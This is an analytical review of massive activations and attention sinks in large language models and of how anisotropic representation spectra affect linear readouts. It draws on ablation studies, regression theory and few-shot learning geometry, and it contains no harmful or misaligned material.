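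1. The first token can attend only to itself, so an early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a particular direction s, almost regardless of which token it is. In seven models, more than 98% of vocabulary entries developed massive activations when placed first.
2. An early feed-forward block greatly amplifies whatever lies along s and writes the result into a few coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in the second of 32 layers.
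3. The residual stream carries these values forward. Later blocks typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same coordinates.
4. Before each later block, normalisation shrinks the vector until little remains except the few large coordinates. The result is nearly the same vector in every text.
5. Many attention heads give this vector most of their attention, which makes the first token an attention sink.
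6. One or a few blocks near the end write values of the same size and opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations before the model makes its prediction.

The second step works because the feed-forward block in these models multiplies two projections of its input together, so its output grows roughly with the square of the input's component along s. For a normalised input h of length √d, the output in an affected coordinate is about

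λ(s·h)² = λ·d·cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between h and s, and λ is a constant for that coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates, a vector in a random direction has an average cos²θ of 1/4,096, which gives an output of about λ. A vector with a cosine of only 0.5 gives 1,024λ. The affected coordinates all share nearly the same s, which explains why they become extreme together and in nearly fixed proportions.

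Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether a token develops massive activations. This would be consistent with the direction s lying mostly along one axis. This type of feed-forward block makes amplification efficient but isn't essential to it. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with only attention blocks, the largest value still reached 637, building up gradually over several layers.

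In LLaMA2-7B, the two large coordinates average about 2,557 and −1,507, so the vector's length is about 2,968. Ignoring the learned scaling, normalisation in the fourth step multiplies every coordinate by √4,096/2,968, or about 0.022. The large coordinates become 55 and −32, while a typical coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The normalised vector is therefore almost the same whether a text begins with "Summer" or "The".

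Attention heads can use such a constant vector because softmax forces their attention weights to sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. If a head's queries match the first token's nearly constant key better than the other keys, most of its attention goes to that token. The head then adds nearly the same vector to every token, much like a fixed bias. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* describes this as almost switching the head off, since the vector it copies from the first token is close to zero.

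Models that mix two kinds of attention provide good evidence for this account. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which most layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, and the rest use ordinary softmax attention. In ten models with one softmax layer in every twelve, the sink token's largest value peaked immediately before a softmax layer in at least 99.4% of cases. When they trained models with the softmax layer at a different depth, the peak moved with it. With more softmax layers, the values stayed high between peaks, as they do in a standard transformer.

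### Zeroing the values or fixing them at their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether models depend on massive activations by changing them in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made the perplexity infinite and lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average over other texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore needs these activations but doesn't use their variation between texts, so they work like a constant.

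*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of them.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
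| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean was harmless in all six models, but setting them to zero ranged from harmless to catastrophic. Owen and colleagues found no clear feature that separates the models that zeroing harmed from those it didn't. One possible explanation is that some models rebuild the activations after they are zeroed. In Gemma-3-12B they grow from layer to layer, so zeroing them only where they first appear may remove just a small part. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also grow in Gemma-3-4B, where zeroing raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172.

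A seventh model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations at all and a perplexity of 5.76. A capable language model can evidently do without them.

Weakening massive activations slightly may even help. Before the attention blocks, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, masked some of the coordinates that normalisation enlarges most. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on five tasks rose from 64.4% to 64.9%. The largest gain, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, was about ten questions out of 1,172, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. It does suggest the model can tolerate a weaker attention sink.

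### One long vector can dominate the spectrum

Massive activations also affect measurements of anisotropy. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves a simple bound for the matrix X whose rows are the representations of a text's tokens at one layer. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the average squared cosine between the first vector and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. Then the largest singular value satisfies

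σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The proof takes one step. The largest squared singular value is the maximum of |Xv|² over all vectors v of length 1. Choosing v along the first token's vector gives exactly M + αR, so the maximum can't be smaller. The squared singular values add up to M + R, so the top singular-value share is at least

(M + αR) / (M + R).

Suppose a text's first token has length 100 and its other 999 tokens have length 1. Then M is 10,000 and R is 999. Even if every other token is at right angles to the first, the top share is at least 10,000/10,999, or 0.909. The effective rank, computed from squared singular values, is at most about 2.5. Without the first token, the others could spread equally over 999 directions.

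Subtracting the mean barely changes this result. If the other 999 vectors average to zero, the mean over the whole text has a length of 0.1, and the top share stays at 0.909 after centring. Centring removes an offset that all tokens share, but this direction comes from a single token. The problem would hardly show in the average cosine, because only 0.2% of token pairs include the first token.

High anisotropy in the middle layers of a language model can therefore come from one token per text. The top share also depends on text length. With 9,999 ordinary tokens instead of 999, its lower bound falls to 0.5, although no individual vector has changed. Studies that report a top share for running text should also report text length and whether first tokens were included.

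In real models the bound is nearly exact in the middle layers, where the first token's vector is longest. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports an average correlation of −0.9, across six models, between the layer-to-layer change in this vector's length and the change in the entropy of the squared singular values. This entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank. In Pythia models, the long vector, the low entropy and the attention sinks all appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000.

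An ablation supports a causal link. When the researchers removed only what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, entropy in the middle layers stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The sink rate, the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, fell to 0 from between 0.85 and 1. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing one stage had only a partial effect.

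It is unclear how isotropic the modified LLaMA3 became. An entropy of 0.5 bits would mean an effective rank of 1.4, which is still extremely anisotropic. But the paper's plots label the entropy as normalised. If 0.5 is a fraction of the maximum entropy, the effective rank is about the square root of its largest possible value. Either way, the ablation shows that the long first token causes much of the measured anisotropy. It doesn't show whether the anisotropy is useful, because the researchers report no change in the model's predictions.

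### Which layers suit which tasks

The same paper argues that this compression helps with some tasks. The researchers trained linear readouts at each layer for classification and tested each layer on 32 embedding tasks such as retrieval and clustering. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where compression is strongest, and was 10–20% better there than in early or late layers.

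Generation behaved differently. When they applied the final unembedding matrix at different layers, perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 by the end of the model. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed roughly flat until about the middle layers, then rose sharply. They conclude that embedding tasks benefit from compressed representations, while generation needs the later layers to restore detail about individual tokens.

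The practical advice to take embeddings from the middle layers seems sound, but the explanation is doubtful. Their theorem shows that one token with a large enough norm can make the whole text look compressed, even if all the other tokens spread evenly. Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio for the last tokens of sentences in Llama 3 rises towards the middle layers, so the representations that carry a sentence's meaning may be using more directions there, not fewer. The two tests also treat layers differently. One used a readout trained for each layer, while the generation test used the unembedding matrix, which was trained only for the last layer and so puts earlier layers at a disadvantage.

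### Training models without massive activations

Ablation only tests finished models, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Their sink rate is again roughly the share of attention heads that concentrate on the first token.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normalisation | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
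| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention gates that depend on the current representation | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only on positions after 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalisation also normalises each block's output, which limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so one huge coordinate no longer shrinks the others. Both changes reduced the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 25 without raising perplexity. Sandwich normalisation lowered perplexity slightly, but this could be chance, since the comparison seems to rest on one training run per version.

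A trained model can thus depend on a feature that another model doesn't need. In LLaMA3 8B, removing the massive activations eliminated the sinks, because the model had learned to build its sinks from them. The DynamicTanh model learned to make the first token a sink without massive activations, and had the highest sink rate in the table.

In one of the last two versions, gates that can turn down an attention head's output removed the largest values and most of the sinks, which fits the idea that sinks let a head do nothing. In the other, training only on later positions reduced the sinks but made the largest value ten times as large, further evidence that the two can change separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text when the context is short.

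These results matter for anisotropy because the first token's length is squared in the bound. The drop from 3,818 to 153 is a factor of 25. In the example above, the same reduction would shorten the first token from 100 to 4 and lower the minimum top share from 0.909 to 16/1,015, or about 0.016. If the ordinary tokens stay the same length, a model can lose most of its measured anisotropy and predict text equally well. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not measure the spectrum, and other directions could dominate once the first token no longer does.

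Owen and colleagues also trained models from scratch and tested them on question answering and reasoning as well as text prediction. In their standard LLaMA model, with 1 billion parameters, the largest activation was 1,416 and average accuracy was 50.3%. With DynamicTanh, the largest activation was 47 and accuracy was 49.9%. A method that rescales the weights during training to control their variance gave 235 and 52.5%. Combining this method with a trainable key and value in each attention head gave 158 and 52.0%, and removed massive activations by the 2024 definition. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with the largest activation, and the combined version beat the standard model without massive activations. Rescaling affects all the weights, so the improvement probably has causes other than the removal of massive activations.

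Giving attention heads an explicit alternative to the first token doesn't always remove massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that adding a trainable key and value to each head eliminated them in GPT-2, with equal performance. Owen and colleagues confirmed that this reduces them in GPT-2, though accuracy on one reasoning task was lower. In their LLaMA model the method failed, and the largest activation was 1,512. GPT-OSS gives each head a learned way to attend to nothing, yet its 20-billion-parameter version still has activations around 43,000. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that they remain because GPT-OSS's built-in sink can't add a constant vector to the head's output. The need for a sink therefore only partly explains massive activations.

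### A test with a protected channel

Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that models do need something like massive activations. The residual stream is a workspace that later blocks can change, but it also has to preserve the final answer. If massive activations are a workaround for this conflict, they should disappear when the model has a separate place to store its answer.

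Vemula therefore split the residual stream in two. Every block can write to and erase from the first part, called the scratch stream. The second is a protected channel, to which blocks can only add, and by the end of training the model makes its predictions from this channel alone. Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters and measured two properties:

- The outlier ratio is the average magnitude of the largest coordinate divided by that of the median coordinate.
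- Start-token concentration is the magnitude of the most prominent coordinate at the first token, divided by its average over all tokens.

These are the results for the larger models, which all had perplexities between 55.4 and 57.7:

| Representation used for prediction | Outlier ratio | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
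| Protected channel | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected channel, stronger penalty on adding to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |

An outlier concentrated on the first token re-emerged in the protected channel. Penalising additions to the channel made the outlier more concentrated, and the same coordinate was then the largest in 96% of layers instead of 58%. Vemula concludes that the outlier probably has a function, because the model rebuilds it wherever the model reads its answer.

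A simpler possible explanation is that the model copied the outlier from the scratch stream into the protected channel rather than rebuilding it there. Each addition to the protected channel is a transformed copy of the scratch stream, the transformation starts out as the identity, and the outlier was in the same coordinate in both streams. If the model needs an attention sink, giving the answer a protected place would not remove that need, because the scratch stream still feeds ordinary softmax attention.

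The table also contains evidence that models do not need the feature. A model with normalised queries and keys predicted text about as well as the standard model, even though its most prominent coordinate was weaker at the first token than elsewhere. The standard model's outlier was not concentrated on the first token either, so it resembles an outlier dimension more than a massive activation. Vemula acknowledges that the models are small and that each result comes from one training run.

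### A possible benefit for robustness

Perplexity on ordinary text could miss an advantage that appears only when inputs change. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose such an advantage in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly to alter the network's prediction. The network is more sensitive to small changes if many of its units are near the point where their nonlinear function switches on or off.

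For a unit with weights w and bias b, the distance from an input x to the nearest point where the unit switches on or off is |w·x + b| / |w|. If one coordinate of x is 1,000 and its weight is 0.1, it contributes 100 to the sum, so small changes in the other coordinates can't switch the unit. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough coordinate keeps every unit in a layer far from its switching point, provided that the coordinate's weight in each unit is large enough. They also found massive activations in image networks without attention, so attention sinks can't be their only cause.

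In several networks, massive activations grew during training as resistance to attacks improved. Fahradyan and colleagues then set the largest values to zero and measured consistency, the percentage of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged:

| Model | Accuracy, intact → zeroed | Consistency, intact → zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer | 71.9 → 59.4 | 39.8 → 21.9 |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | 63.5 → 26.0 | 59.4 → 2.0 |
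| Pythia-160M | 41.2 → 21.1 | 6.6 → 1.0 |

Zeroing the same number of random values changed little. The attacks succeeded more often on models without their massive activations, but deleting these activations had also reduced accuracy, so the lower consistency could be a result of that damage. In language models, massive activations also appear at only a few tokens, so they don't directly move the other tokens away from their switching points. A fairer test would attack two models with the same accuracy, one trained with standard normalisation and the other with sandwich normalisation or DynamicTanh. If the standard model resisted better, that would be evidence that massive activations help it, and not only that it has learned to rely on them.

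## When a dominant direction helps a readout

Removing dominant directions improves pre-trained BERT's sentence comparisons but makes fine-tuned BERT's worse. Linear regression theory suggests that the effect of dominant directions depends on whether the target, the quantity a readout has to predict, varies along them. This could reconcile many of the conflicting results.

### Two directions and ten examples

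Ridge regression is a common way to train a linear readout. It chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + κ|w|²,

where xᵢ is a representation, yᵢ is its target value and κ is a penalty that discourages large weights. Suppose the features are centred and uncorrelated in the n training examples, and the target is an exact linear function of them. Each weight can then be found separately. For a feature with variance λ and true weight w*, the quantity to minimise is nλ(w* − w)² + κw². Setting its derivative to zero gives

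w = w* · nλ / (nλ + κ).

The fraction, called the shrinkage factor, is close to 1 for a direction with large variance and close to 0 for one with small variance. The share of the target's variance that the readout fails to explain is (κ / (nλ + κ))².

With n = 10 and κ = 10, this share is 1/(1 + λ)². The table compares two representations with the same total variance, for a target whose variance is always 1.

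| Variances of the two directions | Target on the first | Target on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 4.55 and 4.55 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

To fit a target of variance 1, the readout needs a weight of only 1/3 along the direction with variance 9, but about 3.2 along the direction with variance 0.1. The penalty discourages large weights, so the readout learns only a small part of the larger one.

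Whether anisotropy helps therefore depends on where the target lies. If the target is equally likely to lie along either direction, the anisotropic representation leaves an average of 0.42 unexplained, compared with 0.03 for the isotropic one. If the target is spread over both directions, the anisotropic representation does better only when more than about 97% of the target's variance lies along the dominant one.

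Whether a target lies on the dominant or the weak direction matters less as the number of examples grows. With 1,000 examples and the same penalty, the unexplained share for a target on the weak direction drops from 0.83 to 0.008.

Label noise adds slightly less error with the anisotropic representation than with the isotropic one. In each direction, it adds σ²/n times the square of the shrinkage factor, where σ² is the noise variance. If σ² is 1, the total is 0.08 for the anisotropic representation and 0.13 for the isotropic one. The anisotropic total is smaller because noise adds little error in directions where the representation has little variance.

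### Task-model alignment

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, extended this reasoning to random training sets and to kernel regression. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs, and kernel regression amounts to ridge regression on a list of features that may be infinitely long. For a linear readout, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs' representations.

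If vⱼ is the target's variance along direction j, their formula for the expected error without noise is

error = (1 / (1 − γ)) · Σ vⱼ · (κ / (nλⱼ + κ))².

The sum contains the same squared term as before. The factor in front, where γ lies between 0 and 1, accounts for chance differences between training sets. The main change is in κ, which is no longer just the penalty that the researcher sets:

κ = penalty + Σ κλⱼ / (nλⱼ + κ).

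Directions that the readout has not yet learned add to κ. Even a readout with no explicit penalty therefore learns high-variance directions first.

Canatar and colleagues measure task-model alignment with the cumulative power C(k), the share of the target's variance that lies in the top k directions. They prove that, with the same kernel and inputs, a target with a higher C(k) than another for every k has a lower relative error for every number of examples.

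They tested the formula on images of handwritten digits, using a kernel that describes a very wide two-layer network. Telling 0 from 1 took fewer examples than telling 8 from 9. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but C(k) rose faster for 0 and 1. A measure based only on the spectrum, such as IsoScore, would not have detected this difference. The two tasks use different images, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the comparison, but the predicted learning curves matched the measured ones closely.

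A dominant direction unrelated to the target doesn't always hurt. In *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) studied data whose covariance matrix has one large eigenvalue and all the others equal. They derived the error of a two-layer linear network that starts from very small weights and fits its training data exactly. A linear readout of fixed representations has the same error if it uses the smallest weights that fit the data.

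Suppose there are three times as many dimensions as examples, and one direction has 21 times the variance of each of the others. Their formula predicts that the readout will leave 1.1% of the target's variance unexplained if the target lies along the dominant direction, and 67% if it is at right angles to that direction. The figure for an isotropic cloud is also 67%, so a dominant direction that is irrelevant to the target does no harm here.

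An irrelevant dominant direction hurt the readout in the two-direction example because the total variance was fixed, so enlarging that direction shrank the other relative to the penalty. Watanabe and colleagues' model has no explicit penalty, the other directions keep their variance, and fitting one extra direction among thousands uses very little of the data. Such a direction is therefore most harmful to a readout with a strong penalty and few examples.

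### Why fitting noise can be harmless

When a representation has more dimensions than there are training examples, a readout without a penalty can usually fit every label exactly, including the noise. This sounds like a recipe for bad predictions, but Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it is nearly harmless. They considered the exact fit with the smallest weights, and defined two "effective ranks" from the eigenvalues that remain after the first k:

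r_k = (sum of the remaining λᵢ) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (sum of the remaining λᵢ)² / (sum of the remaining λᵢ²)

Neither is the entropy-based effective rank. R_k is the participation ratio of the spectrum's tail. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least some constant multiple of n. Up to constant factors, noise of variance σ² then adds

σ² · (k*/n + n/R_k*)

to the error. For the readout to learn the target as well, r₀ should be small compared with n.

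For example, a representation might have ten directions of variance 1 and a tail of 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001, with a total tail variance of 10. With 1,000 training examples, k* is 10 and R_k* is 100,000, so the noise adds about 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000, or 2%, of its variance to the test error.

The second 0.01 comes from noise that the readout stores in the tail:

1. Within the tail, each training example has a squared length of about 10 and is nearly at right angles to all the others. The readout can therefore memorise the noise in one label with a small weight along that example's own tail vector.
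2. A new example hardly overlaps with any of these vectors. The squared dot product of two tail vectors averages 0.001.
3. Each memorised error therefore adds about 0.001/10², or 0.00001, times the noise variance to the error on a new example. A thousand of them add 1%.

The tail also acts as a ridge penalty of about 10, so the top ten directions have a shrinkage factor of 1,000/1,010, or 0.99. If all 100,010 directions had equal variance, the noise would do about as little harm, but the readout would explain only about 1% of the target. A tail of only 2,000 directions with the same total variance would raise n/R_k* to 0.5. The best spectrum for this purpose therefore has a few directions with much more variance than the rest, and spreads the remaining variance evenly over many directions.

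Bartlett and colleagues show that in a finite-dimensional space, adding a small equal variance to every direction can make overfitting benign, even if the eigenvalues otherwise fall exponentially. This holds when there are many more directions than examples and the total added variance is small, but not exponentially small. In an infinite-dimensional space with a fixed spectrum, the conditions are much stricter, and the eigenvalues must fall only just fast enough for their sum to be finite.

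"Harmless" here means only that fitting the noise adds little error. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) shows that under similar conditions the exact fit is nearly as good as ridge regression with the best penalty, whether or not ridge regression can learn the target. In the example, about 98% of a target confined to the tail would remain unexplained. The result also has limited scope for readouts of real models, because a language model with 4,096 coordinates has room for such a tail only if the readout trains on far fewer than 4,096 examples.

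### Learning a new class from a few examples

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) found that variation between classes should have a different shape from variation within them.

They used a simple readout that averages the representations of m examples from each new class and assigns a test image to the class with the nearer average. For two classes of equal size, the error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

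SNR = (s/2) / √(1/(D·m) + o_b/m + o_a).

- s, the signal, is the squared distance between the class centres divided by the total variance within a class.
- D is the participation ratio within class a, the class of the test image.
- o_a and o_b, the signal-noise overlaps, are s times the share of each class's variance that lies along the line joining the centres.

If the classes differ in size, a further term makes errors more common for the wider class.

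High D helps because the averages come from only a few examples. In few dimensions, the distance from a test image to a randomly chosen example varies a lot. In many dimensions, the variation averages out. With s = 0.5 and no overlap, the formula gives these error rates:

| Examples per class | D = 10 | D = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 6% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.02% |

Adding examples does not remove the error caused by overlap. If 4% of the variance within class a lies along the line between the centres, o_a is 0.02, and the error stays near 4% even with unlimited examples. A dominant direction is therefore useful if it separates the classes and harmful if members of one class differ mainly along it. Much of the harm is specific to this readout, because a linear classifier trained on many examples can tilt its boundary to avoid the overlapping variation.

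Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. The readout distinguished pairs of new classes with 92.0% accuracy from one example of each and 98.6% from five. The formula closely predicted which pairs would be hard to distinguish. D rose sharply in the network's early layers. It fell in the last few, where the signal grew, so the layer with the highest D was not the best one for learning new classes.

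High D isn't an advantage for sorting many familiar classes. In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) contrast the few-shot formula with the theory of how many classes a linear readout can separate. In the latter theory, a low dimension within each class is better. Chou and colleagues' formula for the critical number of dimensions is a version of that theory.

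Dimension also does not always account for differences in few-shot accuracy. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) applied the theory to brain scans and artificial networks. Accuracy varied mainly with dimension across most network layers, but with the distance between class centres across regions of the human visual cortex.

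### Many tasks with the same hidden variables

Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about few examples. In their model, a few hidden variables, such as an object's size and position, determine the labels for many two-class tasks. Each task divides the space of hidden variables with a randomly chosen plane. The readout again uses the difference between the class averages, and four quantities determine its average error:

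- Neural-latent correlation, c, measures how strongly the representation responds to the hidden variables overall.
- PR is the participation ratio of the whole representation.
- Signal-signal factorisation, f, is highest when different hidden variables lie along directions at right angles, with equal variance.
- Signal-noise factorisation, s, is highest when irrelevant variation stays out of those directions.

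For p training examples, the formula is

error = (1/π) · arctan √(π/(2p·c²·PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1).

Correlation and dimension matter mainly when there are few examples, because their term in the error shrinks as the number of examples, p, grows, while the factorisation terms remain. Increasing any of these four quantities would reduce the error if the others stayed the same, but changing a representation rarely changes only one.

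Suppose there are 200 independent hidden variables, half with variance 9 and half with variance 1. The first half matter more to the labels on average. One representation copies the variables exactly, while another whitens them. The copy has a lower PR but a higher c, and the product c²·PR is 0.0082 for the copy and 0.005 for the whitened version. On the other hand, f is 0.92 for the copy and 1 for the whitened version. With no irrelevant variation, the formula gives:

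| Training examples | Exact copy (anisotropic) | Whitened (isotropic) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% error | 21% error |
| 10,000 | 10% error | 6% error |

This agrees with Wakhloo and colleagues' general result. The best representation is low-dimensional when data are scarce and becomes flatter as data accumulate, because giving weak variables more variance helps only when there are enough examples to learn how they affect the labels.

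The conflict with Sorscher and colleagues' result is smaller than it looks. Their D counts the dimensions of variation within a class. That variation is irrelevant to the new task, and it does less harm when it is spread over many dimensions. In Wakhloo and colleagues' model, much of the variation is what the readout has to learn. Both results fit the idea that variance should be concentrated in the directions that carry the target and spread out across the others.

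How much whitening helps with 10,000 examples depends on the readout. Averaging can't correct the scale of a direction, however much data it has, but ridge regression with a fixed penalty can.

### When the network learns its own directions

All these theories treat the representation as fixed, but a deep network changes its representations while it learns the task. It can therefore create a dominant direction where one would help, even if the data have none.

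The 2026 conference paper *Weight Anisotropy in Mean-Field Theory* (Göring, Mingard and colleagues) shows this for isotropic data. An earlier version, *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025), gives the details. In the main task, the target is the product of the first four of 35 inputs. There are 52,360 ways to choose four inputs out of 35. A fixed kernel that treats all inputs alike can't favour the right choice in advance, so it needs a very large number of examples.

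A trained two-layer network with 512 hidden units did much better. With 100 examples, the units showed no sign of the target. With 1,000, nine units had become strongly correlated with it, and their weights on the four relevant inputs were much larger than on the other 31.

Göring and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. A unit that happens to be slightly aligned with the target receives larger updates, which improve its alignment. As its predictions improve, the error shrinks, so the other units receive smaller updates and weight decay keeps their weights small.

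A standard mean-field theory, in which each unit responds only to the average of the others, predicted roughly when learning would start but not how far the test error would then fall. A revised theory gives each input its own penalty, which falls as the average squared weight on that input grows, and its predictions closely matched the measured errors. In the standard theory, adding irrelevant inputs lowers the maximum noise at which learning is possible. The revised theory removes this effect, given a small initial preference for the relevant inputs and unlimited data.

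The evidence covers two-layer networks and targets that depend on few inputs, and the anisotropy is in the weights rather than the representations. But when isotropic inputs pass through weights that favour a few of them, the hidden representations generally vary more with those inputs.

*Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) tracks how the eigenvalues of the representation change during training in a wide two-layer linear network. The k-th input direction has variance proportional to k^(−α), and the squared strength of the target along it is proportional to k^(−β). The eigenvalues initially decay with exponent α, as the input variances do. During training, the exponent for the leading directions rises towards 3α + β, then falls to α + β or α + β/2. If α and β are both 1, the exponent rises from 1 towards 4, then falls to 2 or 1.5.

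The temporary rise occurs because the network learns the strongest directions first. The value α + β/2 appears when both layers learn. The two layers then contribute equally to the overall weight along each direction, so the first layer's squared weight along direction k is proportional to the target strength, k^(−β/2). This squared weight multiplies the input variance, so the final spectrum reflects both the data and the task. In the "lazy" regime, where a network fits its data while hardly changing its representations, the exponent stays near α.

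This model assumes that the strongest input directions are also the most important for the target, so it can't show what happens when they are not. It also assumes unlimited data and doesn't address generalisation from a finite sample.

Other assumptions of the regression theories also fail in deep networks:

- **Independent examples.** Like the convergence bound, the formulas assume that the training examples had no part in forming the representation, which is rarely true for a classifier's own last layer.
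- **Independent components.** Bartlett and colleagues assume that each input is a linear mixture of independent variables. They note that this fails even for very wide networks that behave almost like linear models.
- **Squared error.** Classifiers and language models usually minimise cross-entropy, for which there is no simple shrinkage factor.

High variance can also be a sign of memorisation. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) describes a penalty on the length of representations, which its analysis finds mainly suppresses high-variance directions. Networks trained with this penalty generalised about 6.3 times sooner than those trained with strong weight decay. The paper argues that networks use high-variance directions to memorise examples early in training. This fits the alignment theory if the general rule lies along lower-variance directions, but the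 penalty also limits overall length, which could explain some of the speed-up.

### Predictions for similarity, classification and transfer

The theory predicts that irrelevant dominant directions do the most harm in cosine similarity tests, which have no readout to train. It also predicts that removing these directions helps only until training fills them with relevant information, as happened in BERT.

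In classification, training can move the differences between classes into the dominant directions, so anisotropy should usually help, but only a little if labelled examples are plentiful. I-STAR's average gain of about a third of a point is consistent with this. Next-token prediction has an enormous number of examples, so variance should matter even less there, except perhaps for rare tokens.

The theory applies most directly to transfer, because a new readout trains on fixed representations and usually on new examples. Anisotropy should help if the new task depends on the same directions as the old one, but it should hurt if the task depends on detail that the network has compressed, especially when there are few examples. When nobody knows the new task in advance, a more even spectrum is safer.

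One way to test this is to exchange the variances of the principal directions in one network's representations. Comparing networks with different spectra can't test it properly, because they also contain different information. The exchange loses no information if every variance is above zero, and it leaves the participation ratio and IsoScore unchanged. In the example with variances of 9 and 0.1, it would raise the unexplained share from 0.01 to 0.83 for a target on the first direction.
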